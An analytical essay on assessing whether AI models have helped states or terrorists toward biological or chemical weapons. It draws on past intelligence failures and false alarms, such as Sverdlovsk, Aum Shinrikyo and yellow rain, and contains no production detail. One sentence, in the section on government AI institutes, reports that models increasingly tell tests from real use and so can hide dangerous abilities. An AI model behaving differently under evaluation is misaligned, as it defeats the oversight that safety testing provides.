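# Judging whether AI has helped states or terrorists toward biological and chemical weapons: lessons from past intelligence errors

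## What has to be true for AI to have helped someone toward a weapon?

Biological weapons use disease-causing microbes, or toxins from living things, to do harm. Chemical weapons use poisonous compounds such as nerve agents. Two treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, ban them, but some states have built such weapons and some terrorist groups have tried to. In the past few years, governments and AI companies have also begun to worry that general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might supply expertise that would-be weapon makers lack. The same models help scientists develop drugs and vaccines, which makes them dual-use, meaning they can be used for both peaceful and harmful ends.

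Officials have little direct evidence of whether AI has brought a particular state or group closer to a weapon. Intelligence agencies have had the same problem for decades, and they have both overlooked real weapons efforts and reported ones that did not exist. Their experience is useful here only if the claim about AI is clear, and it usually is not. "AI has helped this group toward a weapon" combines several statements, some easy to check and some nearly impossible.

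### Uplift is a comparison

The usual word for the help in question is uplift: the added ability a person or group gains from AI, compared with what they could do without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) pins this down for harmful uses as the marginal advantage a determined user gets from a model over open documents, search engines and ordinary software. For one actor with one goal over one period, it can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

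uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

A chatbot that explains something the actor could have learned just as well from a library adds nothing, however alarming the conversation looks.

Whether AI has helped someone toward a weapon depends heavily on what "without AI" means, and people who measure that help, or "uplift", have not agreed on an answer. OpenAI's safety policy, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. A different policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), takes other publicly available research and tools as the baseline, and by 2026 those include many other AI models. A new model could therefore give large uplift over the tools of 2021 but almost none over what anyone can already download. Some also use "uplift" more loosely. According to *Principles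 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at the think tank RAND count any gain in human performance as uplift, while OpenAI has used the word for differences between one model version and the next.

An assessment also has to distinguish knowledge from skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for cases where AI raises a beginner's practical skill enough for them to carry out a complex technical task competently. Executing a design at the bench takes much more than being able to describe it, partly because it requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and by working with others and that is hard to write down.

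In a real case, nobody can observe how a group that used AI would have performed without it. Researchers can estimate AI's effect on volunteers by randomly assigning them to work with or without a model and comparing the average results, but they cannot do this with terrorist cells or defence ministries. Seeing that a group used AI and performed better is not enough to show that AI caused the improvement, since people who take up AI may be more motivated to begin with, or something else may have changed at the same time.

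The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with cyberattacks. Incidents are plentiful, but the reports on them rarely make it possible to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. The difficulty is greater in biology, where *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* puts the base rate (how often something occurs among comparable cases) of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. Any figure for an attacker's chances without AI is therefore an expert's estimate that can't be corrected against a record of outcomes.

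### Five links between an intention and a weapon

The claim that AI has helped an actor all the way to a weapon holds only if each of these is true:

1. Intent: the actor wants a biological or chemical weapon.
2. Access: the actor can use a model capable enough to matter.
3. Use: the actor has put that model to work on the weapon, and not just on propaganda or homework.
4. Improvement: the model got the actor past a step that was holding it back.
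5. Weapon: the effort produced something usable.

A claim that AI has moved someone *toward* a weapon requires every link in the chain up to and including improvement, but none after it. The probability that the whole chain holds is the product of the probabilities of each link, given that the earlier links hold, so it falls quickly as links are added.

In an invented case, police learn that a dozen extremists have praised poison attacks online, that two of them pay for a chatbot, and that one has asked it about toxic chemicals. A newspaper reports that AI is helping extremists build a chemical weapon. An analyst might put intent at 90%, access at nearly 100% and use for weapons work at 60%, since curiosity or fear could also explain the questions. That makes a 54% chance that the group has tried to use AI for a weapon. But nobody in the group is a chemist and they have nowhere to work, and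 the chatbot's answers don't change either fact. If the analyst allows a 20% chance that the chatbot removed a real obstacle, and then a 10% chance that a usable weapon followed, the overall probability falls to about 11% and then to about 1%. Nearly everything in the police file bears on intent, access and use. Even if all of it is correct, a reader who takes the 54% as the chance of a weapon overstates that chance fiftyfold.

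Working backwards from a weapon to infer that AI helped is no safer. If police found a finished device and a chatbot account in the same house, they would still not know whether the chatbot had helped. The United States had stockpiled biological agents by the 1960s, decades before such chatbots existed, according to *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress.

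Improvement is the hardest link to judge, because it depends on where the actor was stuck. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats a biological attack as a sequence of stages from planning to delivery and multiplies the chances of passing each. As a simplified example, suppose an actor has a 50% chance of getting through the planning and a 1% chance of getting through the practical work, or 0.5% overall. AI that makes the planning certain to succeed raises the overall chance to 1%. AI that instead raises the chance of getting through the practical work to 50% raises the overall chance to 25%. So a model can be very good at supplying information and still add little to the overall chance of success, as long as the practical work remains as difficult.

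The same paper sets out limits to that reassurance. Some stages have several possible routes, and an actor needs only one. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance of getting through the stage, so an analyst who considers only one route will badly underestimate the danger. Laboratory automation and AI design tools have also begun to lower the practical barriers, although none of the work the paper cites demonstrates making a weapon from start to finish.

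### Who the actor is

The same model can give one actor a great deal of uplift and another none, because they face different obstacles. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that assessments should report uplift separately for each type of actor. In their account, a lone individual mainly gains information and troubleshooting advice, but is still limited by what one person knows and can do. An organised group can pool skills and premises to put information to practical use. Insiders already work where the materials and equipment are, and can get past the checks on outsiders.

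States are already highly capable, so their relative gain from AI may be small. Chan and colleagues add that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms for specialists with advanced laboratories.

A lone individual can be an expert. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has a category for solo actors with post-doctoral expertise and little access to facilities, and another for groups of tens of researchers who may have a university laboratory. A skilled person working alone is probably held back by a lack of equipment rather than knowledge, whereas a well-funded group of amateurs is held back by a lack of knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree about whether AI mostly makes capable people more efficient or makes the work possible for novices.

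Several AI companies have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows that the lower thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind concern actors with modest skills or resources, and that the upper ones at Anthropic and OpenAI concern expert-level help. None of these thresholds covers state programs, so when a company announces that a model has not crossed one, readers learn very little about what the model might do for a government.

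### What a program looks like from outside

Producing material for a nuclear weapon leaves many signs, and for most countries an undeclared nuclear facility is evidence of wrongdoing. Biological and chemical programs leave no equivalent evidence, because legitimate factories and laboratories can do much of the same work. OTA wrote of chemical plants that "intent cannot be inferred directly from capability."

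Chemical and biological weapons are hard to detect for different reasons. Military chemical arsenals run to hundreds of tons, so observers have a chance to notice the production, filling and storage. But most of the equipment also has ordinary industrial uses, and civilian chemical plants outnumber nuclear facilities by hundreds to one. A sample can show whether a plant is making weapons, since most chemical warfare agents have almost no civilian use, but inspectors have to get inside the plant to take it.

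A biological program can be much smaller. OTA noted that a few kilograms of agent could be militarily significant and that a program needed no large stockpile. At the research stage, no outward sign clearly distinguishes offensive work from vaccine work. Even an attack may be hard to tell from a natural outbreak. Preparations for delivery, such as field tests, are easier to spot than production, though legitimate activity can hide them too. OTA therefore put particular weight on human sources (agents, defectors and whistleblowers). It also found it somewhat reassuring that there were few legitimate biological facilities to sort through in 1993. That is less reassuring now, given that Chan and colleagues cite a recent count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries.

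Using AI adds nothing to a weapons effort that a satellite could photograph. A question about a failed laboratory procedure looks much the same whether it comes from a vaccine team or from someone trying to make a weapon.

### Who makes the judgment, and what they can see

Intelligence agencies are best placed to learn about intent and physical activity, through informants, purchases and intercepted messages. But *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response*, a chapter of the 2005 report by a US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, found that traditional collection methods worked poorly or not at all against biological threats. An agency may also not know what a suspect typed into a chatbot.

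Government AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test AI models. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* lists their risk teams among those that now consider AI-enabled biological or chemical terrorism a credible concern. The institutes' tests give evidence of how much a model could help someone with access to it, but not of whether anyone hostile has that access. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability.

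Developers run similar tests and can also see how customers use their services. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked efforts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). Such a finding is evidence about use and may hint at intent, but research that "could have led to" weapons may have been innocent, and a company can't see what happens in a user's laboratory. Developers also can't monitor people who download an open-weight model, one whose files are public, and run it offline.

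So the evidence is split between agencies and AI developers. An agency may know about a suspicious laboratory but not about its staff's conversations with a chatbot, while the developer that has those conversations doesn't know the laboratory exists.

### Why so little of the evidence is public

Some of the scarcity comes from law. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who carry out or publish a study of AI assistance in weapons development risk unintentionally breaking national security laws or the two weapons conventions. Some results are also information hazards, knowledge that could do harm if it spread. Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria. How well success at a proxy predicts success at the dangerous task is a matter of judgment.

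Secrecy further reduces the evidence available to outsiders. Governments often classify the relevant data, above all on AI use by states, and companies sometimes withhold test results as too sensitive. The 2005 commission wrote that analysts could have learned a considerable amount about al-Qa'ida's biological weapons program from public or government sources, but that it could not print the details. Testing rules can be secret as well. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as aimed at hacking ability, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text was still unpublished. An outsider who finds nothing in the open record on AI and weapons cannot tell whether investigators looked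 and found nothing, never looked, or found something and kept it secret.

### Missed programs and false alarms

Judgments made on such evidence can go wrong in two ways. A missed program is a real weapons effort that intelligence agencies fail to detect or badly underestimate. A false alarm is a judgment that a weapon or program exists, or is far advanced, when it is not. The 2005 commission found both errors in the same agencies' recent work on biological weapons. They had expressed "high confidence" in an active Iraqi program that investigators later could not find, and had not grasped how ambitious al-Qa'ida's effort in Afghanistan was. If analysts demand less proof before raising an alarm, they will miss fewer programs but raise more false alarms, so reducing both errors requires better evidence or better reasoning from it.

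An agency that is right about a weapons program can still be wrong about whether AI helped it. It might miss that a model solved the program's hardest problem, or wrongly credit the chatbot on the scientists' laptops.

In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. OpenAI did so with GPT-5 while stating that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had this ability. Developers who take such a precaution are making a judgment about a model and the limits of its tests, not a claim about any actor's intent, use or progress. The precaution is therefore neither of the two errors, and it becomes a false alarm only when someone repeats it as news that AI has given terrorists a weapon.

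## How did intelligence agencies miss real weapons programs?

Between the early 1970s and 2001, Western intelligence agencies missed or badly underestimated efforts by the Soviet Union, Iraq, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan to build biological or chemical weapons. Agencies outside Japan did not suspect Aum at all. In the other three cases, analysts knew or guessed that weapons work was under way but misjudged its size, location or progress.

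### The Soviet Union

In 1969 the CIA believed that Soviet commanders were sceptical of biological weapons, whose effects are slow and unpredictable. That judgment informed President Nixon's decision the same year to renounce American biological weapons. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), calls the judgment far off the mark, because Soviet plans for total war included biological attacks on American and NATO targets. Her own account leaves open the possibility that it was roughly right at the time and became badly wrong within two years. Soviet military leaders were losing interest in the late 1960s, until a well-connected biochemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, changed their minds. The Kremlin ordered a new program in 1971 and kept building it after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

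*Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let their experts retire or move to other work once the United States had given up its biological weapons program and a treaty banned such weapons. This left fewer people checking for secret programs. Officials also assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

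The Soviet biological weapons program that intelligence agencies overlooked employed about 65,000 people. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology and drug enterprise. Many Biopreparat plants did make medicines and veterinary products, but Davis estimates that real civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites.

Most of the scientists did not know what they were working on when they joined. Smithson describes four levels of secrecy. At the first, recruits accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs, such as studying how a bacterium causes disease, and found it odd that they could not talk to colleagues in the laboratory next door. Those cleared for the second level were told that the work was for defence against an American program. Scientists learned that it was offensive only at the third level, and about particular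 weapons only at the fourth. Few ever knew everything their own institute did. A foreign agency that recruited a typical employee might therefore have received a sincere account of medical or defensive research.

Analysts also went wrong by expecting Soviet sites to look like American ones. Captured German files and overhead photographs pointed to Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, as a biological test site. But in a 1965 report, US analysts declined to label it one, partly because its test grids were small and did not resemble American proving grounds. The Soviet military did in fact test its biological agents there, on animals in the open air.

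The best clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the American response through declassified documents. Rumours reached the West that October through an émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, and the CIA at first thought the evidence too weak to blame a weapons facility. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city. The agencies had held this material for months but had not known to look at it.

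By March 1980, most US agencies saw a "high probability" that the Sverdlovsk facility still had an active biological warfare program, according to the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The State Department accepted that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but disagreed that this proved current production.

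Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The explanation was not absurd, since anthrax was endemic to the region and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine its evidence, and he was not convinced. The reports were mostly second-hand and contained no cases of intestinal anthrax, and an American academic living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of spraying toxins in Southeast Asia. Meselson helped to investigate that charge, which turned out to be unsubstantiated. In 1988 he called the meat explanation "completely plausible". Other scientists pointed out that even a leak might have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows.

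The length of the outbreak also misled the agencies. People kept dying for nearly two months, but experts thought inhaled anthrax caused symptoms within days, so US analysts assumed the later victims had eaten infected meat. Researchers later rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that symptoms could take weeks to appear.

The dispute ended only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, told President Bush that the American accusation was correct. Meselson then led a team to the city. Autopsy slides showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax, and most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team concluded that spores had escaped from the military facility. The team estimated the release at a gram or less, small enough that the work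 could have been defensive, while US analysts thought it must have been pounds. The agencies had identified the right place and disease, but they may have overestimated the quantity, and they were wrong about the mechanism. The Defense Intelligence Agency had described an explosion, but a missing filter had caused the leak.

The Sverdlovsk accident exposed only one site in the Soviet biological weapons program. Through the 1980s, US analysts tried to work out the rest from photographs, intercepts, informants and scientific journals. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* accused Moscow of running an offensive program. The same sentence repeated the accusation about Southeast Asia, which probably made the claim less credible. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said the decade's estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times."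 Even so, Wampler and Blanton judge that the American allegations understated the problem.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain and described the whole Soviet biological weapons system. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses Kremlin papers to show what followed. Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990, and that August the Soviet foreign minister took talking points that denied everything to a meeting with his American counterpart. When Western experts visited four sites in January 1991, staff had hidden what they could and memorised cover stories. The visitors grew more suspicious anyway, because over this and later visits they saw chambers for testing explosive dispersal and far more containment than the stated research needed.

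Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director and one of the few people with access to all of it, defected in 1992, but his American debriefers were slow to believe him. One senior army scientist dismissed his account of genetically engineered agents as "sheer fantasy", and officials began to accept it only after a veteran of the old US program joined the sessions. Another insider, Serguei Popov, said US intelligence officials waited eight years after his arrival to debrief him. The public also learned late, since no newspaper named Pasechnik until 1994, according to Zilinskas of the Monterey Institute of International Studies.

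### Iraq before 1991

Iraq dates its biological program to 1974. The early work faltered, but the government revived it in 1983, and its staff eventually grew to about 500. Israeli and American agencies were warning about the program by the late 1980s, and just before the 1991 Gulf War the CIA reported that Iraq had deployed bombs and rockets filled with anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraq had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

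The agencies knew much less about where Iraq made and kept its biological weapons. Experts who had seen the intelligence said the picture was "based more on probabilities than evidence". Smithson uses the coalition's bombing targets to judge what the agencies knew, because the targets show which sites analysts thought mattered. Analysts correctly identified two sites, Salman Pak and Al Taji. They listed a third, Al Muthanna, as a chemical weapons complex but did not know about its biological work. They wrongly identified two other plants as producers, and aircraft destroyed a baby milk factory that had no part in the program. Bombs hit 19 storage bunkers but none of the places where Iraq had put its filled biological weapons.

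Two of Iraq's most important sites survived the war undamaged. Analysts had searched for weapons plants by looking for heavy security and elaborate air handling. They knew about Al Daura, a vaccine plant with the country's only high-containment production lines, but it had no conspicuous security, and Iraq had converted it to make toxin only a few months earlier. The failure to identify Al Hakam, Iraq's dedicated production plant, is harder to excuse. It was isolated in the desert and heavily guarded, and its layout copied that of Al Muthanna.

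After the war, Iraq destroyed the weapons in secret, disguised Al Hakam as a maker of pesticide and animal feed protein, and had its scientists sign a document accepting execution if they talked. Unlike satellites, the inspectors of the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) could walk through the buildings, question the staff and come back when the answers did not fit. Some of them realised on the first biological inspection that the Iraqis were lying, but UNSCOM took until 1995 to gather enough evidence to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological agents. Hussein Kamal, who had run the program, defected to Jordan that August with some of its secrets, but Smithson credits the inspections with exposing the program.

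The inspectors also improved the satellite intelligence. American photo analysts at first objected when reports from the ground contradicted their readings. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, brought the two groups together to examine the images, and the analysts' interpretations improved once the inspectors had explained what the buildings were like. It remained unclear how much of its program Iraq had kept. In 1999 Davis wrote that UNSCOM had no confidence that the program was over, although Smithson thinks the destruction of Al Hakam and other key materials had effectively ended it. After underestimating Iraq's program in 1991, intelligence agencies overestimated it in 2002.

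### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on five Tokyo subway trains. Fourteen people died and more than 6,000 were injured. US Senate staff investigated the cult for the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) and found that American agencies had not appreciated the danger until the day of the attack. One senior law enforcement official told the staff that the cult's members "weren't on our radar screen."

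The organisation was large and visible. The staff estimated that it had 40,000 to 60,000 members, most of them in Russia, and more than a billion dollars in assets. It had kept an office in New York since 1987 and recruited scientists openly.

Police and customs officers in Japan and Australia had come across parts of the cult's weapons work. In June 1993, about a hundred people in a Tokyo neighbourhood complained of foul fumes from a building linked to the cult. Members later said they had been releasing anthrax there, in one of several failed biological attempts. That September, Australian customs officers searched the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, and a group of members as they arrived in Perth. The officers seized acids and other chemicals, some in containers marked as hand soap. A court fined two men about $1,750 each, and Australia refused the group further visas. The cult bought replacement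 chemicals locally and tested sarin on sheep at a remote farm. Police learned about the tests only after the Tokyo attack.

The clearest warning came in June 1994, when sarin killed seven people in the Japanese city of Matsumoto. Suspicion first fell on a former chemical salesman, though none of the chemicals he kept at home could have caused the poisoning. Two weeks later, a strange smell spread around the main compound of the cult Aum Shinrikyo. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the cult refused to let police in, and the police did not pursue the matter. In January 1995 an outside analyst, Kyle Olson, wrote that Matsumoto had been a terrorist rehearsal and that the next sarin attack would come in the Tokyo subway. His forecast shows how much an outsider could work out without secret information. But people remember it because it came true, and no one has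 counted the forecasts from those months that proved wrong.

Japan's police came closer than foreign agencies to detecting Aum's weapons program. In the Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’*, the official then in charge of criminal investigations said police suspected before the attack that the cult had sarin and had planned to search its premises as early as 22 March. The Senate staff learned of police evidence that Aum's leaders had found out about a coming raid and staged the attack to disrupt it.

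### Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan

Before the US invaded Afghanistan in October 2001, its intelligence agencies had known for some years that al-Qa'ida members had trained in crude ways of making toxins. Analysts judged that the group had "probably" obtained a small quantity of a much more dangerous agent. The agent's name remains secret, and the *Case Study* of Afghanistan in the WMD Commission's 2005 report calls it Agent X. Analysts also knew of a facility that could have produced biological agents, but had no evidence that anyone was using it for that.

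The agencies then learned from documents, prisoners and searches of buildings that a well-organised biological program had run for two years before September 11. It had several sites, two of them with commercial equipment and specially trained staff. An official of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center told the commission that the agencies had "entirely missed" the program's size and scope, and might never have understood it without "a couple key pieces of paper" found in Afghanistan.

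The agencies were only partly wrong about al-Qa'ida. They had judged correctly that it had little ability to cause mass casualties with such weapons, and the war barely changed their view of its chemical work. The commission also doubted some of the later reporting, including reports that the group had obtained and isolated biological agents.

The commission mainly blamed a lack of informants inside al-Qa'ida, followed by the way analysts had divided the subject. Specialists in weapons programs mostly studied states with modern factories, and in 2000 some of them thought that terrorism analysts were exaggerating. They did not see a weapons program in a group with little technology, based in a country with little infrastructure. Terrorism analysts understood al-Qa'ida but had less technical expertise, and the two sets of analysts often did not work together. Even correct judgments could rest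 on poor analysis. Analysts had no hard data when they reached their most serious judgment, that Usama bin Laden had no nuclear device.

### What exposed each program

| Effort | Start | Early clue | What exposed it | Time from start to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1971 (new program) | Anthrax leak, 1979 | Defector, 1989 | 18 years |
| Iraq | 1983 (revival) | Agency warnings, late 1980s | UN inspectors, 1995 | 12 years |
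| Aum Shinrikyo | By October 1992, when it sought Ebola samples | Chemicals seized in Australia, 1993 | Its own attack, March 1995 | About 2½ years |
| Al-Qa'ida | About 1999 | Reports of training, late 1990s | Papers and prisoners after an invasion, 2001 | About 2 years |

Satellites, intercepts and other technical collection exposed none of the four programs. A defector exposed one, inspectors exposed another, and the other two came to light only through an attack and a war. Four famous cases can't give a reliable failure rate, but they suggest that technical collection is useful when combined with information from people. The photographs of Sverdlovsk became useful once émigrés had said where and when to look, and the photographs of Iraq became useful once inspectors had been inside the buildings. Without such help, analysts relied on what they expected a weapons site to look like and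 passed over Vozrozhdeniye Island and Al Daura.

Iraq's time in the last column would be 21 years if counted from 1974, and for the last four of those years Iraq was hiding a program whose weapons it had already destroyed. The two groups have much shorter times than the two states, but not because they were easier to detect. Aum exposed its program by attacking, and the United States invaded Afghanistan in response to September 11, not to anything it had learned about Agent X.

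### What an AI-assisted effort would have in common with these

Anyone using AI to work on a weapon could hide behind the same kind of civilian cover as Biopreparat or Al Daura, and could operate on a smaller scale. Much of the evidence that exposed those programs came from people. The Soviet program had 65,000 employees who might defect, and Iraq's had 500 whom inspectors might question. If AI allows a group to manage with fewer specialists, fewer people could inform on it. So far this is only an inference, and it depends on AI replacing skilled staff.

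Secrecy could also hide a weapons program from an AI developer, much as it did from Biopreparat's recruits. A developer that sees only one user's questions about how a bacterium behaves knows about as much as a Soviet scientist at the first level of clearance.

The big difference with AI is that a company may hold a record of the work itself. The nearest precedent is Aum's attempt to buy scientific software in the United States in early 1995. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the cult's buyer would not tell one company, Tripos, what the software was for or give any detail about who he was buying it for. Tripos was suspicious from early on but still installed a trial copy worth more than $500,000 on the cult's computer. A laser firm, Zygo, became suspicious of a different order, contacted the export licensing authorities and never completed the sale. None of this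 led anyone to the sarin before the attack. Afterwards, law enforcement officers intercepted the disk drive with the Tripos software on its way to Tokyo, and Senate investigators were able to reconstruct the purchases within months from company records and interviews.

Tripos's chief executive said the software Aum bought was much more sophisticated than making toxins required, and that people without long experience would struggle to use it. The purchase was therefore evidence of Aum's intentions but not of its progress. An AI developer's records could be more informative than an invoice, because they may contain the user's questions and the model's answers. The records could still go unread until after an attack, as the Sverdlovsk photographs went unexamined until rumours emerged. They also would not cover models that people run offline.

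### The misses that nobody has found

Luck played a large part in exposing most of the four programs. A maintenance crew forgot a filter, an institute director decided to defect, and soldiers found some papers during a war fought for other reasons. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls Aum's the most extensive non-state biological program "unearthed to date", since larger ones may remain undiscovered.

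A list of known misses can't show how many programs agencies have missed, because it doesn't show what share of missed programs come to light. Four known cases would imply about five missed programs in all if four in five come to light, but about forty if only one in ten does.

The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. A program is more likely to come to light if it employs thousands of people, its owner loses a war or collapses, or it ends in an attack. A handful of people who worked quietly for a year, failed and gave up would probably leave no trace. Such a group is closer than Biopreparat to the AI-assisted effort that officials now worry about. The times in the table may also understate how long programs stay hidden, because a program that is still hidden has no end date. Even exposure can be partial. A decade after Pasechnik defected, Davis wrote that the capability of the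 old Defence Ministry sites, which Western experts had not been able to visit, remained largely unknown.

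## How did they report weapons that were not there?

False alarms are easier to study than missed programs because officials made the claims in public, where others could check them. Four are well documented: the "yellow rain" that American officials blamed on Soviet toxins in the 1980s, a factory in Sudan that American missiles destroyed in 1998, Iraq's supposed arsenal in 2002, and a series of claims about jihadists after September 11. All four had some evidence behind them, but much of it would have looked weaker after a fairly ordinary check.

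### Yellow rain in Southeast Asia

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Southeast Asia, as Tucker recounts in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (2001). Most of the evidence came from refugees. Hmong villagers who had fled Laos, and Khmer soldiers on the Thai border, described about 400 attacks. Many spoke of a yellow rain falling from aircraft, and some handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota then reported finding trichothecenes, a group of fungal poisons, in such samples and in the blood and urine of supposed victims.

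*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) uses declassified telegrams to show how the case was discredited. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Other laboratories examined a hundred or more samples, and all of them were mostly pollen too. American officials replied that the Soviets must have added pollen to carry the toxin into people's lungs. But a Smithsonian specialist found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots held the same mixture. A Yale bee expert recognised the spots from their description as bee faeces. In 1984 he and Meselson watched a swarm in Thailand cover an acre or more with yellow spots while flying too high to be seen easily. Chinese scientists had published the same explanation in 1977, after villagers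 in Jiangsu province also mistook such a shower for poison from aircraft.

The evidence from interviews was also weak. In 1979 a US Army team had its interpreters select only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks for interview. From late 1983 a joint team from the State and Defense Departments re-interviewed some of the witnesses and questioned their neighbours. One man who had described attacks he saw "with his own eyes" now said he had heard about them from others.

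A US Army laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples, and British, French and Swedish laboratories found none either. A 1987 Army intelligence report listed positive results for 24 of 146 people who had not been in any attack. That rate, about 16%, is lower than the nearly 40% that the Minnesota laboratory had published for supposed victims, so the control results alone don't settle the matter. But most of the supposed victims had trekked for weeks before anyone took their blood, and Army experiments on monkeys suggested that the traces would be useful as evidence for only about six hours.

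Meselson was a party to this dispute, and he had been too ready to believe the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk. However, most of the results that undermined the charge came from government laboratories and the US government's field team. US military intelligence replied that the attacks had largely stopped by 1983 and that the toxin had broken down in storage. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson's *Yellow Rain* (1987) noted that the government was still repeating the charge that year. The government has never withdrawn the charge, according to ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021). A few outside researchers still considered the question open in the 2000s.

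### The al-Shifa factory

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qa'ida bombed two American embassies in East Africa, US cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum. A laboratory had found EMPTA, a precursor of the nerve agent VX, in a soil sample that one operative had collected for the CIA. American officials inferred a link to Osama bin Laden because he had put money into Sudan's Military Industrial Corporation, which they believed owned the plant. The owner of record was a businessman named Salah Idris.

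Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who were on the National Security Council staff at the time, defended the strike in The New York Review of Books in December 2001 but conceded that senior officials had overstated the evidence. The CIA knew that al-Shifa made medicines, but cabinet members never received that information. Officials announced that the plant was involved in making chemical weapons, when the intelligence showed only that EMPTA was present. Within weeks of the attack, the press reported that senior people in the State Department and the CIA thought the evidence was too thin to justify the strike, according to the Acronym Institute (1998).

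Idris commissioned his own tests, and *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reported that European laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product, EMPA, in samples from the site. EMPTA's absence means little, because the chemists could recover less than 2% of it from Sudanese soil after five days. EMPA should last for years, so its absence is stronger evidence against EMPTA having been there. EMPTA's rapid breakdown also raises a question about the American sample, which reportedly waited a month for analysis. It should have held little EMPTA by then, unless it had started with a great deal or someone had stored it in a way that slowed the breakdown.

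In a 2002 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Benjamin objected that a chemist who reported negative findings was working for a man suing the United States, had never visited the site and had published nothing. Firefighters' hoses and seasonal rain had also washed the ruins before anyone took samples. These are fair points, and the American government could have answered them by releasing its own data or sending part of its sample to a second laboratory.

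An al-Qa'ida defector later testified that colleagues had told him of chemical weapons work in another part of Khartoum in 1993 or early 1994. Benjamin and Simon think both sites were probably involved, but acknowledge that, given this testimony, the missiles may have hit the wrong one. Nobody has shown that al-Shifa made or stored a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* describes a separate American charge that Sudan's government used chemical weapons in 2024, and the al-Shifa case has no bearing on it.

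### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence", in a joint National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had biological weapons and chemical agents. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country. According to the WMD Commission's summary, the group found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and its biological weapons at about the same time, and found no good evidence that it had resumed making either. Saddam Hussein still hoped to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended. In the commission's view, almost the only thing the agencies had got right was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed.

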